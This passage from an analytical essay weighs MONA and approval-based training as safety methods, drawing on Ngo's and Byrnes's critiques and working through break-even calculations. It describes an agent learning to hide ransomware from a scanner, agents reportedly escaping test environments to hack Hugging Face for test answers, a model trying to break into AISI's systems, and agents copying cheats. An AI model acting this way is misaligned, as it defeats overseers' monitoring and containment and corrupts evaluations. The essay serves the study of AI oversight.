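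They make the exception because training against a monitor can teach a system to evade it. They imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware, until a scanner detects the malicious code. If the scanner's result feeds into ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Even an overseer who had never thought of this trick would see no benefit in compressing the code, so approval would not reward that step. They compare a weak monitor to a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to spread.

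The premise that the harm is limited looks weaker now. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. These incidents suggest that $h$ has risen, which raises the threshold for accepting strange strategies. But Farquhar and colleagues would turn to MONA when monitoring fails altogether, and incidents that somebody noticed don't show how often that happens.

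Richard Ngo, whose 2020 objections Farquhar and colleagues cite, doubted that short-sighted training buys much safety. A system may have to think about distant consequences to work out what its overseer will approve of, so training it on approval need not make it a short-sighted thinker. He also pointed out that any approval score $M$ can be turned into a reward for ordinary, long-sighted training:

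$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the situation that follows action $a$. The subtracted term cancels the value of whatever the agent can do next, so the best long-sighted policy picks the same actions as the short-sighted one. Ngo argued that if the two kinds of training can lead to the same behaviour, short-sightedness cannot be what makes a system safe.

Defenders of approval accept the mathematics but reply that, in practice, people make different mistakes with each method. A developer who rewards outcomes will usually reward something simple, such as profit, and a small error there can lead to a dangerous plan being rewarded. A small error in approval is more likely to reward one bad step. The MONA experiments give this some support, since both agents received the same rewards and only the one with ordinary training learned the hacks. There is less disagreement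 than it seems about the system's goals, because Farquhar and colleagues say that their method removes an incentive and guarantees nothing about those goals.

Ngo's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a system writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, an overseer has to predict the rest, and an accurate prediction would contain the propaganda and might persuade the overseer. A prediction too vague to persuade the overseer may also be too vague for judging a plan that depends on details, such as the design of a rocket. This suggests that an overseer good enough to reject few unfamiliar valid strategies may be easier to manipulate, though nobody has tested this. Ngo later distinguished more clearly between predicting consequences and waiting to see them, but kept his conclusion.

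Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, is more worried about the loss of capability. He agrees that the approach solves the narrow problem it addresses, in which overseers unknowingly reward an AI's small steps towards gaining power. But he expects the loss to be very large once AI is powerful enough to transform the world, and "potentially infinite", in the sense that such a system might achieve nothing significant under this approach. For the systems of the time, he thought the approach might not reduce capability and might even increase it.

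Only one of his reasons concerns moves like AlphaGo's move 37. Another is that the overseer lacks context. For example, an AI system designing an aeroplane might propose asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers its bolts. The overseer would need almost as much information about the project as the system has to see that this is the right question, and not one of a thousand similar questions that wouldn't help. His third reason is that people get things done by resolving their own uncertainties, and an overseer cannot see what the system is uncertain about. A request to buy a $225 safety standard looks equally sensible whether or not the system already has the information in it.

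These two arguments imply that an overseer could reject or overlook good steps that contain no strange idea. Researchers could test the first by showing overseers different amounts of a project's history and measuring how the false rejection rate changes. The problem may be smaller for language models, which learn from human text and start with mostly sensible proposals, so the overseer has fewer useless ones to sort out. Byrnes warns that his argument assumes a different kind of AI and might not apply to language models, and that good counter-arguments may exist. In his 2025 updates, he identified the idea with MONA but kept his conclusion. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, whose version of the proposal he was examining, is more hopeful about how much danger it would remove.

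Others have argued that supervising each step can improve performance. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which sets out the position of the research organisation Ought, points to tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy, where results come too late or not at all. Outcome-based training is not available for these tasks, so there is no training gap. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports better performance in mathematics from feedback on each step than from feedback on the final answer. This is weaker evidence for MONA than it sounds, because MONA also stops later rewards from counting towards earlier steps. Giving feedback on the steps of a calculation is also very different from approving a strategy that nobody understands.

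Although their conclusions differ, Byrnes and the MONA researchers both expect the loss of capability to matter most for very capable systems, which could also do the most harm. If $g$ and $h$ both rise tenfold, the threshold in the break-even rule stays the same. A large loss of capability is therefore not enough to show that approval is a net loss. Byrnes would also need to show that the gain grows faster than the harm, or that the valid share is high, and his opponents would need to show the reverse. Neither side has measurements of this for the systems they have in mind.

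### Between accepting and refusing

An overseer can test unfamiliar strategies in a sandbox and accept only those that pass. Suppose 90% of the valid strategies in the example pass, and 10% of the harmful ones do. Accepting them gains 900 points and does 400 points of damage, so testing is worthwhile if each trial reduces the score by less than about 1.7 points. If more than 22.5% of the harmful strategies passed, the policy would lose points even if the trials themselves did not reduce the score.

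The developer therefore has to measure how many harmful strategies pass, including ones that are harmless only during testing, and how well the sandbox contains what runs in it. In one of AISI's tests, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. It did no damage, but only because those systems were secure. As with other trials, the results should stay out of training, so a sandbox is better for deciding whether to use a finished strategy than for granting approval.

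Another option is to set the standard by the stakes. Rearranging the break-even rule gives the largest average harm at which acceptance still pays:

$$h_{\max}=\frac{v}{1-v}\,g$$

With $v=67\%$ and $g=5$, this is the limit of 10 points from the example. An overseer could accept strange proposals for laying out a report but refuse them for changing a payment system. To do this, the overseer must estimate $v$ for each type of task and the harm that an action could do, including in rare bad cases. An agent might also combine many small actions into a large one. In related advice for MONA, Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable damage in one go.

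Lenient approval of low-stakes tasks could also teach a model habits that spread to other tasks. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that saw an empty record. These agents were copying an example rather than being trained, but InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in worse ways. A developer should therefore test a leniently trained model on simulated high-stakes tasks and add any harm found there to $h$.

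A third option for low-risk tasks is a longer planning horizon. In the MONA experiments, longer horizons generally improved performance but eventually brought the hacks back. To choose a horizon, a developer needs the trusted score and the hacking rate at several lengths. Suppose that going from three steps to five raises the average score by 4 points per task, not counting the harm from hacks, and makes hacks 2 percentage points more common. The change is worthwhile if a hack does less than $4/0.02=200$ points of harm. If the developer's checks catch only half of the hacks, the true increase is 4 percentage points and the limit is 100 points.
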